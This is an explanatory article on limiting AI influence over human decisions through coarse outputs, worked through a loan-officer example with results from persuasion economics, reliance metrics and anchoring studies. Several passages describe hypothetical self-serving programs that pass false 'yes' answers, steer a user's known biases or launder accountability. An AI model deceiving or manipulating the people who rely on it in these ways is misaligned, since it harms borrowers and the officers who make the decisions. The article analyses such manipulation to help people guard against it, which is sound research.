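# Restricting AI systems to coarse answers as a way to limit undue influence on people

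## What coarse output is and which kinds of influence it is meant to limit

An AI system gives coarse output when it answers from a small set of possible messages, each of which combines several more detailed ones. For example, a lending program might show a bank employee "yes" or "no" instead of a percentage. Economists, medical regulators and AI safety researchers have all considered coarse output, partly as a way to limit undue influence. An AI's influence is undue if it moves a decision further than the evidence in its output warrants, or if it serves the AI's aims instead of the user's. Coarse output can also increase influence, because a bare "yes" hides any uncertainty in the answer.

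### One loan application, six answers

Suppose an AI system estimates that a loan applicant has a 62% chance of repaying, and a loan officer decides whether to approve the loan. Suppose also that the system's estimates are calibrated, so that about 62% of all applicants given this estimate repay. The system could give the officer its estimate in any of these forms.

| Form | What the officer sees | What the form removes |
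|---|---|---|
| Exact score | "62%" | Nothing of the estimate itself |
| Rank | "14th of 40 applicants" | The level of risk, and the gaps between applicants |
| Three-colour signal | "Amber", for scores from 40% to 70% | The position within the band |
| Yes or no | "Yes", for scores above 50% | The distance from 50% |
| Unordered set | "Acceptable: a smaller loan; a loan with a guarantor" | The score, and any preference between the two actions |
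| Silence | No answer | The whole estimate, unless the officer can infer something from the silence |

Even full disclosure, which means showing the exact score, carries advice. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), a theoretical paper, treats a probability as containing an implicit recommendation, which people may follow too closely. For example, if wrongly approving and wrongly refusing are equally bad, a 62% probability that approving is correct amounts to a recommendation to approve.

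A rank is coarse only in a loose sense, since 40 applicants can receive 40 different ranks. It leaves out the scores, and many different sets of scores would produce the same order. The 14th applicant might have a 62% chance of repaying or a 95% chance. The difference matters little to a loan officer who has money for exactly 20 loans, but an officer who must turn away bad risks needs to know it. A rank also shows how an applicant compares with the others, which the applicant's score alone does not.

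Coarse outputs such as colour bands and short scales are already common. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, mention a dental platform that sorts disease risk into three colours, and pretrial risk scores that run from 1 to 6. They define coarsening as dividing the range of signals into fewer cells. In their study, some loan specialists see only a "yes" or "no" for whether a score is above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. An applicant who scores 62% gets a "yes" at the 30% and 50% thresholds but a "no" at 70%, even though the evidence is the same.

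The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. If the bank gains *G* from a repaid loan and loses *L* on a default, approving an applicant with repayment chance *p* pays on average when

$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

If a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns, the threshold for approval is a 50% chance of repayment. If a default costs four times as much, the threshold is 80%, and approving the applicant with a 62% chance of repaying loses money on average. An officer who sees only "yes" cannot redo this calculation and has to rely on how the person who set the threshold weighed the costs.

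The unordered set also depends on someone's view of what is acceptable, but it leaves the officer a choice. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) argues that a set of recommendations lets users apply their own preferences, while a single recommendation can bias the outcome. A prediction set is a related statistical form. It is an unordered list of candidate answers that contains the right one a stated fraction of the time.

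A system can convey information even when it withholds an answer, which researchers call abstention whether or not the system announces it. If the program abstains on every application, the officer learns nothing, but if the officer knows that it abstains only between 40% and 70%, an announced abstention carries the same information as "amber". An unannounced abstention is riskier because the officer may assume that the program found nothing wrong.

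### Misplaced weight and manipulation

Automation bias means giving an automated system's output more weight than it deserves. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) credits Mosier and colleagues with naming it and dividing it into errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as when a loan officer suspects that a payslip is forged but approves the loan because the screen shows "yes". In an error of omission, a person misses what the system misses, as when the program raises no fraud warning and the officer therefore never examines the payslip. When the system is silent, the officer has no wrong answer to follow but can still make errors of omission.

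Under-reliance is giving an AI's output less weight than it deserves. For example, an officer who has seen several false fraud alarms might ignore a correct one. Human-factors researchers call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse", and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause disuse. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also connects under-reliance with "algorithm aversion", in which people ignore accurate recommendations or avoid a system altogether.

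Anchoring is the tendency for the first number a person sees to shift their later estimate towards it. If "62%" stays on the screen from the previous applicant, the officer's estimate for the next one may drift towards it. Anchoring is harder to spot when the number is relevant, because a relevant score should move the estimate somewhat and only the excess is an error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists anchoring on the first suggestion among common mental shortcuts. In that broader sense, removing the number does not remove the problem, because a suggestion such as "yes" can also be an anchor.

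Manipulation is harder to define. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which works through honest argument. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by whether the process gets around a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. A lending program manipulates the officer in this sense if it invents a deadline to hurry a doubtful approval.

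Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find no agreed definition of manipulation and sort the existing ones by incentives, intent, covertness and harm. In their sense, a system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training, whether or not the system wants anything. An AI's "aims" can be understood the same way.

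### An honest adviser and a self-serving one

These definitions cover two problems. An honest but fallible system may report its best estimate to a person who weighs it badly, or a system may choose its answers to serve its own ends. Coarse output could help with either problem, but for different reasons, and a remedy for one can fail against the other.

Dreyfuss and Hoong model the honest case, in which the designer and the loan officer want the same outcome and only their beliefs may differ. The designer commits in advance to a public rule that turns each score into a message. The officer combines the message with their own reading of the application, perhaps badly. Suppose the costs justify approving anyone above 50%, but a distrustful officer insists on 70%. This officer would wrongly refuse an applicant shown as "62%", but may approve the same applicant if shown only "yes", because they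 cannot tell the applicant from others at 80% or 95%. The coarse message can therefore improve the decision by increasing the system's influence.

The remedy works only if the program follows the rule. Suppose its developers reward it for lending volume, and it has learned to display "yes" for some applicants at 35%. The officer still cannot tell these applicants from the strong ones, so pooling, which overcame excessive distrust of a program that followed the rule, now hides false answers among true ones. Training the officer to follow advice more readily would make the problem worse.

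Protection against a self-serving system may do little for a person who misjudges honest advice. A low-bandwidth oracle, a question-answering AI that can only choose from a short list of permitted answers, cannot invent a deadline. But if a loan officer gives honest approvals too much weight, restricting the wording does not help, and leaving out the percentage may remove the one thing that would have prompted a second look. Carroll and colleagues mention restricting a system's possible actions as a way to remove its incentive to influence people. How far a short list of answers achieves this depends on what the answers do. If every "yes" releases a loan, the program still has a good deal of influence, even with only two possible answers.

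Answers can also become coarse without anyone designing them to be. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) considers algorithms that can only recommend, and treats the case of a biased human judge separately from a strategic setting in which the two sides disagree about the ideal decision. In the strategic setting, disagreement alone makes the information passed between them coarser. A vague answer may therefore be a sign of conflicting aims rather than a safeguard against them.

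In practice, a user may not know whether a system is merely fallible or manipulative. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system can learn manipulative behaviour its designers never intended, either by imitating human text or through training on clicks and approval. A program that looks merely fallible could make errors that tend to be profitable.

### How researchers measure influence

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of a person's final decisions that match the AI's answer. Ibrahim and colleagues object that it cannot distinguish influence from coincidence, since an officer who would have approved anyway also counts as agreeing. In most experiments, participants therefore decide alone first, then see the AI's answer and may revise their decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used a procedure of this kind.

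Recording people's decisions before and after they see the AI's answer makes it possible to calculate a switch fraction, which is the number of times they switch to the AI's answer divided by the number of times they first disagreed with it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures appropriate reliance only in these disagreements, because cases where people already agreed with the AI do not clearly show reliance.

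For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

An officer who starts at 40%, sees the AI's 62% and settles on 51% has moved 11 of the 22 points, which gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it in full. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) counts any positive weight as reliance. The formula can't be used for coarse answers such as "yes" or "amber" because they aren't numbers. The switch fraction works for a yes or no, but to apply it to an exact score, researchers must first decide whether the score counts as a yes or a no.

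These figures do not measure whether the influence was beneficial. To measure that, researchers separate cases where the AI is right from cases where it is wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks at cases where the user and the AI initially disagree. It defines over-reliance as how often the user switches to the AI's answer when the AI is wrong, and under-reliance as how often the user does not switch when the AI is right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a similar measure of automation bias, proposed by Goddard and colleagues, that counts the correct first judgements that people abandon for a wrong output.

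A made-up example shows why the separation matters. An AI gives the right yes or no on 80 of 100 applications. An officer working alone is right on 60 of those 80 and on 10 of the 20 that the AI gets wrong, for a total of 70. The two disagree on 30 applications, and the AI is right on 20 of them. The table gives four ways the officer might respond.

| Response to the 30 disagreements | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy overall | Accuracy where the AI is right | Accuracy where the AI is wrong |
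|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 70% | 70% | 75% | 50% |
| Always switches | 100% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Switches on the 20 where the AI is right | 90% | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| Switches on 20, of which the AI is right on 10 | 90% | 70% | 88% | 0% |

The officer who always switches to the AI's answer adopts all of its errors but still makes better decisions than one who never switches, so higher agreement is not a fault in itself. In the table, 90% agreement occurs with both the best result and one of the two worst. Accuracy on the 20 applications where the AI is wrong also needs careful interpretation, because the officer was already wrong on 10 of them before seeing any advice. Raees and Papangelis show that the traditional counting method classifies such cases as over-reliance, even though the advice changed nothing.

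In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise a deeper objection to the usual definitions. These require people to follow the AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, even though nobody knows at the time whether it is right. Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability of following the AI when person and AI disagree, and compare it with the level a rational decision-maker would choose with the same information. If nothing in the files helps the officer sort good advice from bad, the best policy is to follow the AI on all 30 disagreements, since it is right on two thirds of them. Under the usual definition, this policy counts as over-reliance in all ten cases where the AI is wrong, but under Guo and colleagues' definition it never does.

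Now suppose the files do contain enough to sort the advice perfectly, so that 90 correct decisions are possible. The officer who always switches gets 80 right, losing 10 by relying on the AI too often. The officer in the last row switches as often as the best one but loses 20 by switching in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss. Coarse output could reduce the first and increase the second. A yes-or-no answer might bring an officer's overall reliance closer to the right level, but it would also hide the difference between 51% and 99%, which would have helped the officer identify doubtful advice.

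Accuracy is a weaker guide when the system may be self-serving. A program could judge most loan applications correctly and still err mainly in ways that increase lending, so researchers would also have to check the direction of its errors. Many questions have no correct answer to check against. Akbulut and colleagues instead record people's beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with an AI, give them a chance to act on those beliefs, and compare the changes with those in a control group that reads information cards. They separately count how often the AI uses manipulative cues. A program that can only answer yes or no has no wording to search for such cues, so researchers would have to look for manipulation in the pattern of its answers and in what people do with them.

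## How much influence a limited set of messages can carry

### Counting the possible actions

A short list of permitted messages limits how many different things an AI can lead a person to do. Suppose a loan officer has read an application and then sees one of *k* messages from a lending program. If the program affects the officer only through the message, each message leads to one action on that application, so the program can bring about at most *k* different actions. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2019) builds on the same limit for beliefs. With *k* messages, a sender can leave a rational listener with at most *k* different beliefs, however much the sender knows.

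With *k* possible messages each time, *T* answers can form *k<sup>T</sup>* different sequences, and the officer can act differently after each one. Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't increase this number, because those answers already determine which question comes next.

| What the program may send | Possible histories | Equivalent number of yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|
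| One yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Twenty answers of yes or no | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| Twenty answers of yes, no or silence | 3,486,784,401 | About 32 |
| A paragraph of 100 words, with ten plausible choices for each word | 10<sup>100</sup> | About 332 |

The count of possible messages must include every difference the officer can notice. A program that can answer "yes" or "no", either at once or after a minute, can send four different messages. Combining answers from several oracles multiplies the number of possible histories in the same way.

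A program may also choose a series of answers as a whole. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (2017) models a sender who sees all the cases in a series before choosing the messages, so one message can carry information about several cases. Twenty answers about twenty loans could then work as a code, if the reader responds to the pattern.

The last column of the table is in bits, which do not measure stakes. A "yes" is one bit whether it releases a loan of €1,000 or €100 million. Average bits per answer can mislead even more. By Shannon's standard measure, a program that rejects one applicant in 100 conveys an average of only about 0.08 bits per application, yet someone may lose a house with each rejection. In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) tie the measurement of information to decisions. They call a measure valid if it matches the value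 of news in some decision problem.

The counting bound limits how many outcomes are possible but not how bad they can be. With one yes-or-no answer, the officer can check beforehand that both resulting actions would be acceptable, but nobody can do that for a million histories.

### Why a perfect reasoner never gains from a coarser message

Fewer messages do not necessarily improve decisions, and they never do for an ideal user, who updates beliefs by the laws of probability and maximises expected benefit. The statistician David Blackwell proved this in the early 1950s. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) states that, for such a user, a more informative signal is at least as good in every decision problem. This is because an officer who sees "62%" can always treat it as "yes", so everything the officer could do with the coarse message is still possible with the exact one.

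Suppose a program gives scores of 40%, 62% and 90% equally often, and a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns. The officer should then approve only applicants above 80%. With exact scores, the officer approves the 90% group, and each of those loans earns on average half of what a repaid loan earns. If the program shows only "yes" for scores above 50%, the applicants marked "yes" have an average repayment chance of 76%, which is below 80%, so the officer has to refuse everyone and the bank earns nothing. Moving the threshold to 80% would let the bank earn as much as it does with exact scores, but no threshold would let it earn more.

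The argument assumes that the officer reasons perfectly and that the program shares the officer's aims. A self-serving program might choose different answers once the list of permitted messages changed. The argument also counts the effort the officer saves as a benefit, so decisions can still get worse if an exact score leads the officer to stop checking. A coarser message can help when any of these assumptions fails.

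### Users who misjudge the evidence

Whitmeyer studies people who distort the correct probability in some consistent way. Apart from a special case with only two possible states of the world, every such distortion creates some situation in which the person would do better with less information.

One of Whitmeyer's examples concerns a person who underreacts to information. In lending terms, a repaid loan earns 20 and a default costs 30, so the officer should approve anyone above 60%. Half of all applicants repay. The program gives scores of 0%, 62.5% and 87.5% equally often, but the officer moves only halfway from the 50% average towards each score, so he or she treats 62.5% as about 56% and wrongly refuses those applicants. If the program merges the two higher scores into "yes", a "yes" means a 75% chance of repayment. The officer treats it as 62.5% and approves. The average profit per application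 rises from about 4.6 to 5, the same as a perfect reasoner would earn with the exact scores. The coarse message gives the program more influence and improves the decisions. Dreyfuss and Hoong's calibrated coarsening relies on a similar effect.

Even a yes-or-no answer can be too informative if the person receiving it overreacts. Suppose the profits and losses are the same as before, but "no" means certain default and "yes" means a 56.25% chance of repayment. A perfect reasoner would refuse everyone. An officer who overreacts and takes "yes" to mean a 62.5% chance approves those applicants, and the bank loses about 1.7 per application on average. The bank would have done better with no answer at all, because the officer would have kept the estimate at 50% and refused everyone.

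Overreacting to information is more dangerous than underreacting to it. Whitmeyer cites earlier proofs that a person who underreacts is never worse off with some information than with none, whereas for a person who overreacts there is always some decision problem in which the losses have no upper limit. In a related paper, von Beringe and Whitmeyer find that a malevolent adviser can always exploit people who overreact but never people who underreact. Restricting the output to two messages does not remove this danger, since two were enough in the example above.

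### Users who stop checking

Advice can also worsen decisions by replacing evidence that people would have collected themselves. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a rational person who sees AI advice, decides how much further evidence to buy, and then acts. They judge the person's final action without subtracting the cost of the evidence, as a bank might judge a loan without counting the loan officer's effort.

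Chen and colleagues prove that advice never lowers the average quality of the final action when the world can be in only two states, such as "will repay" and "will default", but that it can when there are three. In their example, a patient has a 30% chance of a condition for which treatment helps slightly, a 10% chance of one for which it helps a lot, and a 60% chance of one for which it does harm. Without advice, the doctor pays for diagnostic information before deciding. Advice can leave the doctor confident enough to skip this step, even though the information would have led to better treatment on average. Whenever harmful advice exists, Chen and colleagues can construct a series of increasingly informative signals that first make decisions worse and then improve them.

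Their guarantee for two states assumes that the cost of evidence depends on how much uncertainty it removes, and it can fail if each check costs the same. Suppose a phone call to the employer always reveals whether an applicant will repay, and the officer calls only if the chance of a wrong decision is above 20%. Wrong approvals and wrong refusals are equally bad. The table compares two made-up programs, each of which gives its four scores equally often.

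| Possible scores | Decisions with exact scores | Decisions with "yes" or "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 40%, 60%, 95% | Officer checks the middle two groups; 97.5% correct | Officer checks everyone; 100% correct |
| 10%, 25%, 75%, 90% | Officer checks the middle two groups; 95% correct | Officer checks no one; 82.5% correct |

In the first row, "yes" stands for an average of 77.5%, which leaves enough doubt to justify a call. The coarse answer reduces the program's influence and improves the decisions. In the second row, "yes" stands for 82.5%, so the officer follows it without checking, and the coarse answer increases the program's influence and makes the decisions worse. Without the program, the officer would have called about everyone and made no mistakes, but this would have taken more effort.

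### Why a biased adviser can credibly give only ranges

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of an adviser whose aims differ from the listener's. Economists call this setting "cheap talk", because messages are free to send and the adviser has not committed to a rule for choosing them. The listener knows how the adviser's aims differ and interprets each message accordingly. Crawford and Sobel found that in every equilibrium, meaning a pattern that neither side could gain by changing alone, the adviser in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected errors in the proof, but the theorem holds.

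Suppose the right size for a loan is equally likely to be anything from €0 to €100,000, and only the adviser knows it. The officer wants to lend that amount, while the adviser wants to lend €5,000 more. For each of them, the loss grows with the square of the difference between the loan and the amount they want. Exact reports cannot be credible, because if the officer believed them, the adviser would add €5,000 to each one. The officer would then subtract €5,000, and the adviser would add still more.

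A broad range can be credible because claiming the next range up would increase the loan by too much. Let the full scale run from 0 to 1, so that the adviser's bias *b* is 1/20, and let the boundaries between ranges be θ<sub>1</sub>, θ<sub>2</sub> and so on. On hearing a range, the officer lends its midpoint. If the truth lies exactly on the boundary θ<sub>n</sub>, the adviser must be indifferent between the ranges on either side. The amount the adviser wants, θ<sub>n</sub> + *b*, therefore has to lie halfway between the two midpoints:

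$$\theta_n + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\theta_{n-1}+\theta_n}{2} + \frac{\theta_n+\theta_{n+1}}{2}\right), \quad \text{so} \quad \theta_{n+1}-\theta_n = (\theta_n-\theta_{n-1}) + 4b.$$

Each range must therefore be 4*b* longer than the one below it, as Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT lecture notes, also derives. If the lowest range has length ℓ, then *N* ranges fill the scale when

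$$N\ell + 4b\,(1+2+\dots+(N-1)) = N\ell + 2N(N-1)b = 1.$$

Since ℓ must be positive, *N* ranges are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. With a bias of 1/20, this quantity is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. The boundaries are at 2/15 and 7/15, or about €13,300 and €46,700. The adviser can in effect say only "small", "medium" or "large", and the officer lends about €6,700, €30,000 or €73,300 in response. A bias of 1/100 would allow seven ranges. A bias of 1/4 or more would allow only one, so the adviser could convey no information.

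Allowing more messages would not help the officer, because the adviser could still convey only three ranges. The officer's typical error, measured as the root mean square, is about €12,600 with three ranges, €15,300 with two, and €28,900 with no advice. A rule that allowed only two answers would therefore reduce the adviser's influence and make the loans worse.

The officer's suspicion also makes the loans less accurate. If the officer let the adviser set the loan, it would be wrong by only €5,000 each time. Wolitzky notes that more outcomes become possible when the listener can commit in advance to a way of responding. Such a commitment would be risky for an officer who did not know how large the adviser's bias was.

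Some conflicts of interest prevent an adviser from conveying any information. Wolitzky gives the case of an adviser who always prefers the same one of two actions, as a program would if its developers rewarded it for every approval. Its "yes" would convey no information, so a fully rational officer would ignore it, though a less careful one might still follow it.

A ranking can be credible even when a direct recommendation is not. Wolitzky describes an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller offers two products and earns the same from either. The buyer has no reason to believe a claim that both are excellent, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. If the seller says only which is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides gain. The seller would have a reason to lie if one product were more profitable.

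### How a persuader can use a yes-or-no answer

A self-serving adviser does better if it can commit to a rule. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow study a sender who publicly chooses how to investigate a question and must then report the result honestly. In their best-known example, a prosecutor wants convictions, and a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge acquits everyone without further evidence and convicts 30% after a perfect investigation.

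The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that has two possible results. It returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so the "guilty" group contains 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants. The judge knows this but still convicts all 60, because a 50% chance of guilt is just enough to convict under the model's assumption that an indifferent judge does what the prosecutor prefers.

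The judge decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, the same number as if everyone were acquitted. The prosecutor has raised the conviction rate from zero to 60% without making the decisions more accurate, even though the judge reasons perfectly and knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a persuader never needs more messages than the listener has actions. Any more elaborate scheme has an equivalent in which each message recommends one action and the listener follows it. When the decision is binary, a persuader can therefore achieve as much with two messages as with unlimited messages, so restricting a committed persuader to "yes" or "no" offers no protection in this setting.

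The same can happen with a lending program that never breaks its published rule. Suppose its scores are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the officer should approve only applicants who score above 80%. With exact scores, the officer approves 20% of applicants and the bank makes a profit. A developer who wants more loans could instead have the program show "yes" for every score above 60%. These applicants have an average repayment chance of 80%, so the officer is just willing to approve them. Approvals double to 40%, and the bank's expected profit falls to zero. The coarse answer increases the program's influence and makes the decisions worse. Requiring the exact score would undo the harm.

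The prosecutor's success depends on knowing what the judge believes. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who does not know what share of defendants are guilty, only that the court convicts 40%. A mistake about that share can leave the prosecutor with no convictions. If only 20% of defendants were guilty, about 37% of those labeled "guilty" by the investigation described above would actually be guilty, and the judge would acquit them all.

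Influence also depends on whether the adviser commits to a rule for its answers before seeing the evidence. A prosecutor who could say anything after seeing the evidence would always say "guilty", and the judge would learn nothing. Software with a fixed and tested threshold is closer to the committed prosecutor, while a system that can adapt its answers to each case is closer to cheap talk. So a reliable track record, which normally makes advice more useful, can also make a self-serving adviser more persuasive.

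### Fewer messages than actions

A limit on the number of messages can restrict a committed persuader when the listener has more actions to choose from than the persuader has messages. Aybas and Turkel prove that, in this case, an extra message never hurts the persuader, and that moving from *k* messages to *k* + 1 raises the persuader's payoff by at most 2/(*k* − 1) times its previous value, if the worst possible payoff counts as zero. A third message can therefore at most triple the payoff, and an eleventh can add at most 22%.

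The proof starts with the persuader's best scheme with *k* + 1 messages and merges the two messages that contribute least to the payoff. Those two contribute at most 2/(*k* + 1) of the total. Merging them loses no more than that, so a scheme with *k* messages can always secure the rest. This bound applies to every persuasion problem of this kind, and Aybas and Turkel show that some problems reach it.

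Aybas and Turkel also solve a class of problems in which the listener has one safe action and several risky ones. In a lending version, there are three loan products, each suited to one type of borrower. Half of all applicants are type A, a quarter are type B and a quarter are type C. The officer refuses the loan unless one product is likely enough to suit the applicant, while the program's developer wants the officer to approve a loan of any kind. The table shows their solution for an officer who needs 70% confidence and for one who needs 80%.

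| Confidence the officer needs | Permitted messages | Right product | Wrong product | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Three | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% | Two | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 80% | Three | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | Two | 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% |

With three messages, the program can get every applicant a loan by truthfully naming the right product. With two, it cannot name all three products. If the officer needs 70% confidence to approve a loan, the program recommends A or B for every borrower, including those of type C. Everyone still gets a loan, so the limit does not reduce the program's influence, but a quarter of borrowers get the wrong product. If the officer needs 80% confidence, recommending A or B for all the type C borrowers would leave the officer too unsure to approve. The program instead recommends only product A, and includes as many type B and C borrowers as it can while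 keeping the officer willing to approve. The limit reduces the program's influence in this case, but the officer gains nothing on average from listening to it.

The restriction limits the persuader more when there are many possible actions. In another of Aybas and Turkel's examples, the persuader succeeds every time with eight messages available, half the time with five, and one time in eight with two.

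Credit ratings offer some evidence that senders stretch coarse categories in this way. Aybas and Turkel cite Griffin and Tang's study of 916 collateralised debt obligations (bundles of debt that banks divide and sell) issued between 1997 and 2007. On average, 75.5% of each deal was rated AAA, the top grade, while the rating agency's own model supported only 63.4%. Among AAA portions of deals issued before April 2007, only 1.3% met the agency's published AAA standard for default risk, and 92.5% met only the standard for the next grade down. Aybas and Turkel consider these findings consistent with their model, although the findings alone do not show what the agency intended.

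### Programs that learn how a user responds

A program can also gain influence by learning how a particular person reacts to its scores. *Decision-aid or Controller?* first considers a decision-maker with a fixed habit. In one example, a loan manager underweights high probabilities and turns a score *n* into a perceived chance of

$$g(n) = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{n}+\sqrt{1-n}}.$$

If a loan applicant has an 80% chance of repaying and the program reports 80%, the manager acts as if the chance were 67%. If the program reports 94% instead, the manager acts as if it were 80%. The false score corrects the manager's error, but a developer could use the same method to get too many loans approved.

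The program has what the paper calls "full control" if, for every applicant, some recommendation would lead the decision-maker to the decision the program aims for. This fails only when that decision is outside the range the decision-maker would ever choose. For example, no score would secure a lenient sentence from a judge who never gives one for a certain crime. The program can also learn the decision-maker's habit from past decisions, even if it reported honestly while collecting them. In the paper's main example, it can do this using two cases that look the same to the decision-maker but received different scores, as long as the other cases vary enough. Such a pair is not strictly necessary.

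Coarse output would weaken this kind of control. Among applicants who look alike to the manager, a yes-or-no program could lead to only two decisions, and it's possible that neither would suit an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying. The restriction would prevent helpful corrections as well as harmful ones. The paper leaves the effect of a fixed list of recommendations to future research.

Its results change once the person notices the manipulation and responds strategically. Suppose a judge prefers decisions with twice the odds that the program aims for. When the program honestly reports 50%, the judge chooses 67%. The program adjusts by reporting 33%, which brings the decision back to 50%. The judge works out the adjustment and again chooses 67%, so the program lowers its report to 20%. If the two keep adjusting in turn, the program eventually reports almost zero for nearly everyone,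 and the judge can learn almost nothing from its scores.

If both sides choose their strategies at the same time, the outcome follows Crawford and Sobel's model. If they disagree about the ideal decision, the program can convey only which of a limited number of intervals the true value falls in, and if they disagree strongly enough, it conveys nothing. A judge who understands the conflict therefore limits the program's influence without any rule about its output, but also loses accurate information. The paper does not explain how a judge would detect the manipulation. Until the judge does, they are in the same position as the loan manager, and the program can still steer the decision with an exact score. The paper warns that the judge would take responsibility for such decisions while the program's designer got the results they wanted, a problem it calls "accountability laundering".

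## How numbers and list positions pull human judgement

A figure such as "62%" or a ranked list influences a loan officer beyond the information it provides. The number gives the officer a starting point for their own estimate, and the ranking affects which applicant they look at first. Coarse output can leave out both, but whether this reduces undue influence depends on how strongly numbers and list positions affect people's judgement, and on whether a label such as "high risk" affects it any less.

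### Why estimates move towards a number

In an experiment described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. The participants first judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel showed 10 and 45% when it showed 65, even though the wheel carried no information about the United Nations. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

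Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 111)* (2018) calls anchoring robust and notes that one of the first large multi-laboratory projects reproduced it. In that project, people who first considered a low figure for the height of Mount Everest typically guessed 11,800 feet, and those who first considered a high figure typically guessed 34,500.

Psychologists disagree about why this happens, and their explanations have different implications for coarse output. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. They gave students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 when the numbers were in ascending order and 2,250 when they were in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted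 too little. If this explanation is right, giving people more time should reduce the effect.

Another theory holds that a number brings to mind facts that fit it. An officer who sees a low repayment score would then notice the missed payments in the file more readily than the steady salary. A label such as "high risk" could have the same effect. However, researchers failed to replicate one of this theory's key findings.

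A third theory is that the number changes how people use the answer scale, not what they believe. In support of this, an anchor usually has no effect on a later estimate on a different scale, and comparing the target with an object instead of a number has no effect in the standard experiment. If this theory is right, replacing a score with a label should remove most of the pull.

*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) proposes that people avoid estimates that feel too extreme. It reports seven studies (5,279 participants), six of which varied how far people could move from the anchor. On this account, an adjustment feels larger when it uses up most of the available range, so a very short scale could strengthen anchoring. For example, an officer who wants to change "high" to "low" on a three-level scale has to go all the way to the other end.

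### Precise and round numbers

Exact scores may influence people more than round ones. *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment* (Janiszewski and Uy, 2008) reports five studies in which people adjusted less from a precise number than from a rounded one. Janiszewski and Uy suggest that a precise number makes people think in smaller units. An officer who starts from "60%" might adjust in steps of ten points, while one who starts from "62.4%" might move one point at a time. If both take the same number of steps, the second officer ends up much closer to the starting score.

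The evidence that an anchor's precision affects how far people adjust from it is thinner than the evidence for anchoring itself. The first study had only 43 students, according to Replication Index. FORRT's *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists only one replication of one of the studies. That replication supported the main claim but found no sign of an interaction that the original had reported.

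If the effect extends to AI scores, rounding them would be a mild form of coarse output that keeps most of the information. Rounding to the nearest ten leaves eleven possible scores. An officer with an approval threshold of 50% would lose little, but one with a threshold of 62% could no longer tell an applicant at 58% from one at 64%. Rounding might also correct a false impression, because a figure such as "62.4%" makes a program whose estimates are typically wrong by ten points look more reliable than it is.

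### When the anchor is an algorithm's answer

A risk score should move people's estimates to some extent, unlike the number on a wheel of fortune. In one online experiment, participants rated how likely 40 real defendants from Florida were to reoffend. Each profile included a numerical score and a risk level from COMPAS, a program that courts in many US states use to predict reoffending. The researchers lowered the scores by up to three points on a ten-point scale for one group and raised them by up to three points for the other. The ratings averaged 3.88 in the first group and 5.96 in the second. Since the scores shown to the two groups differed by at most six points, the difference in average ratings was at least a third as large as the difference in scores.

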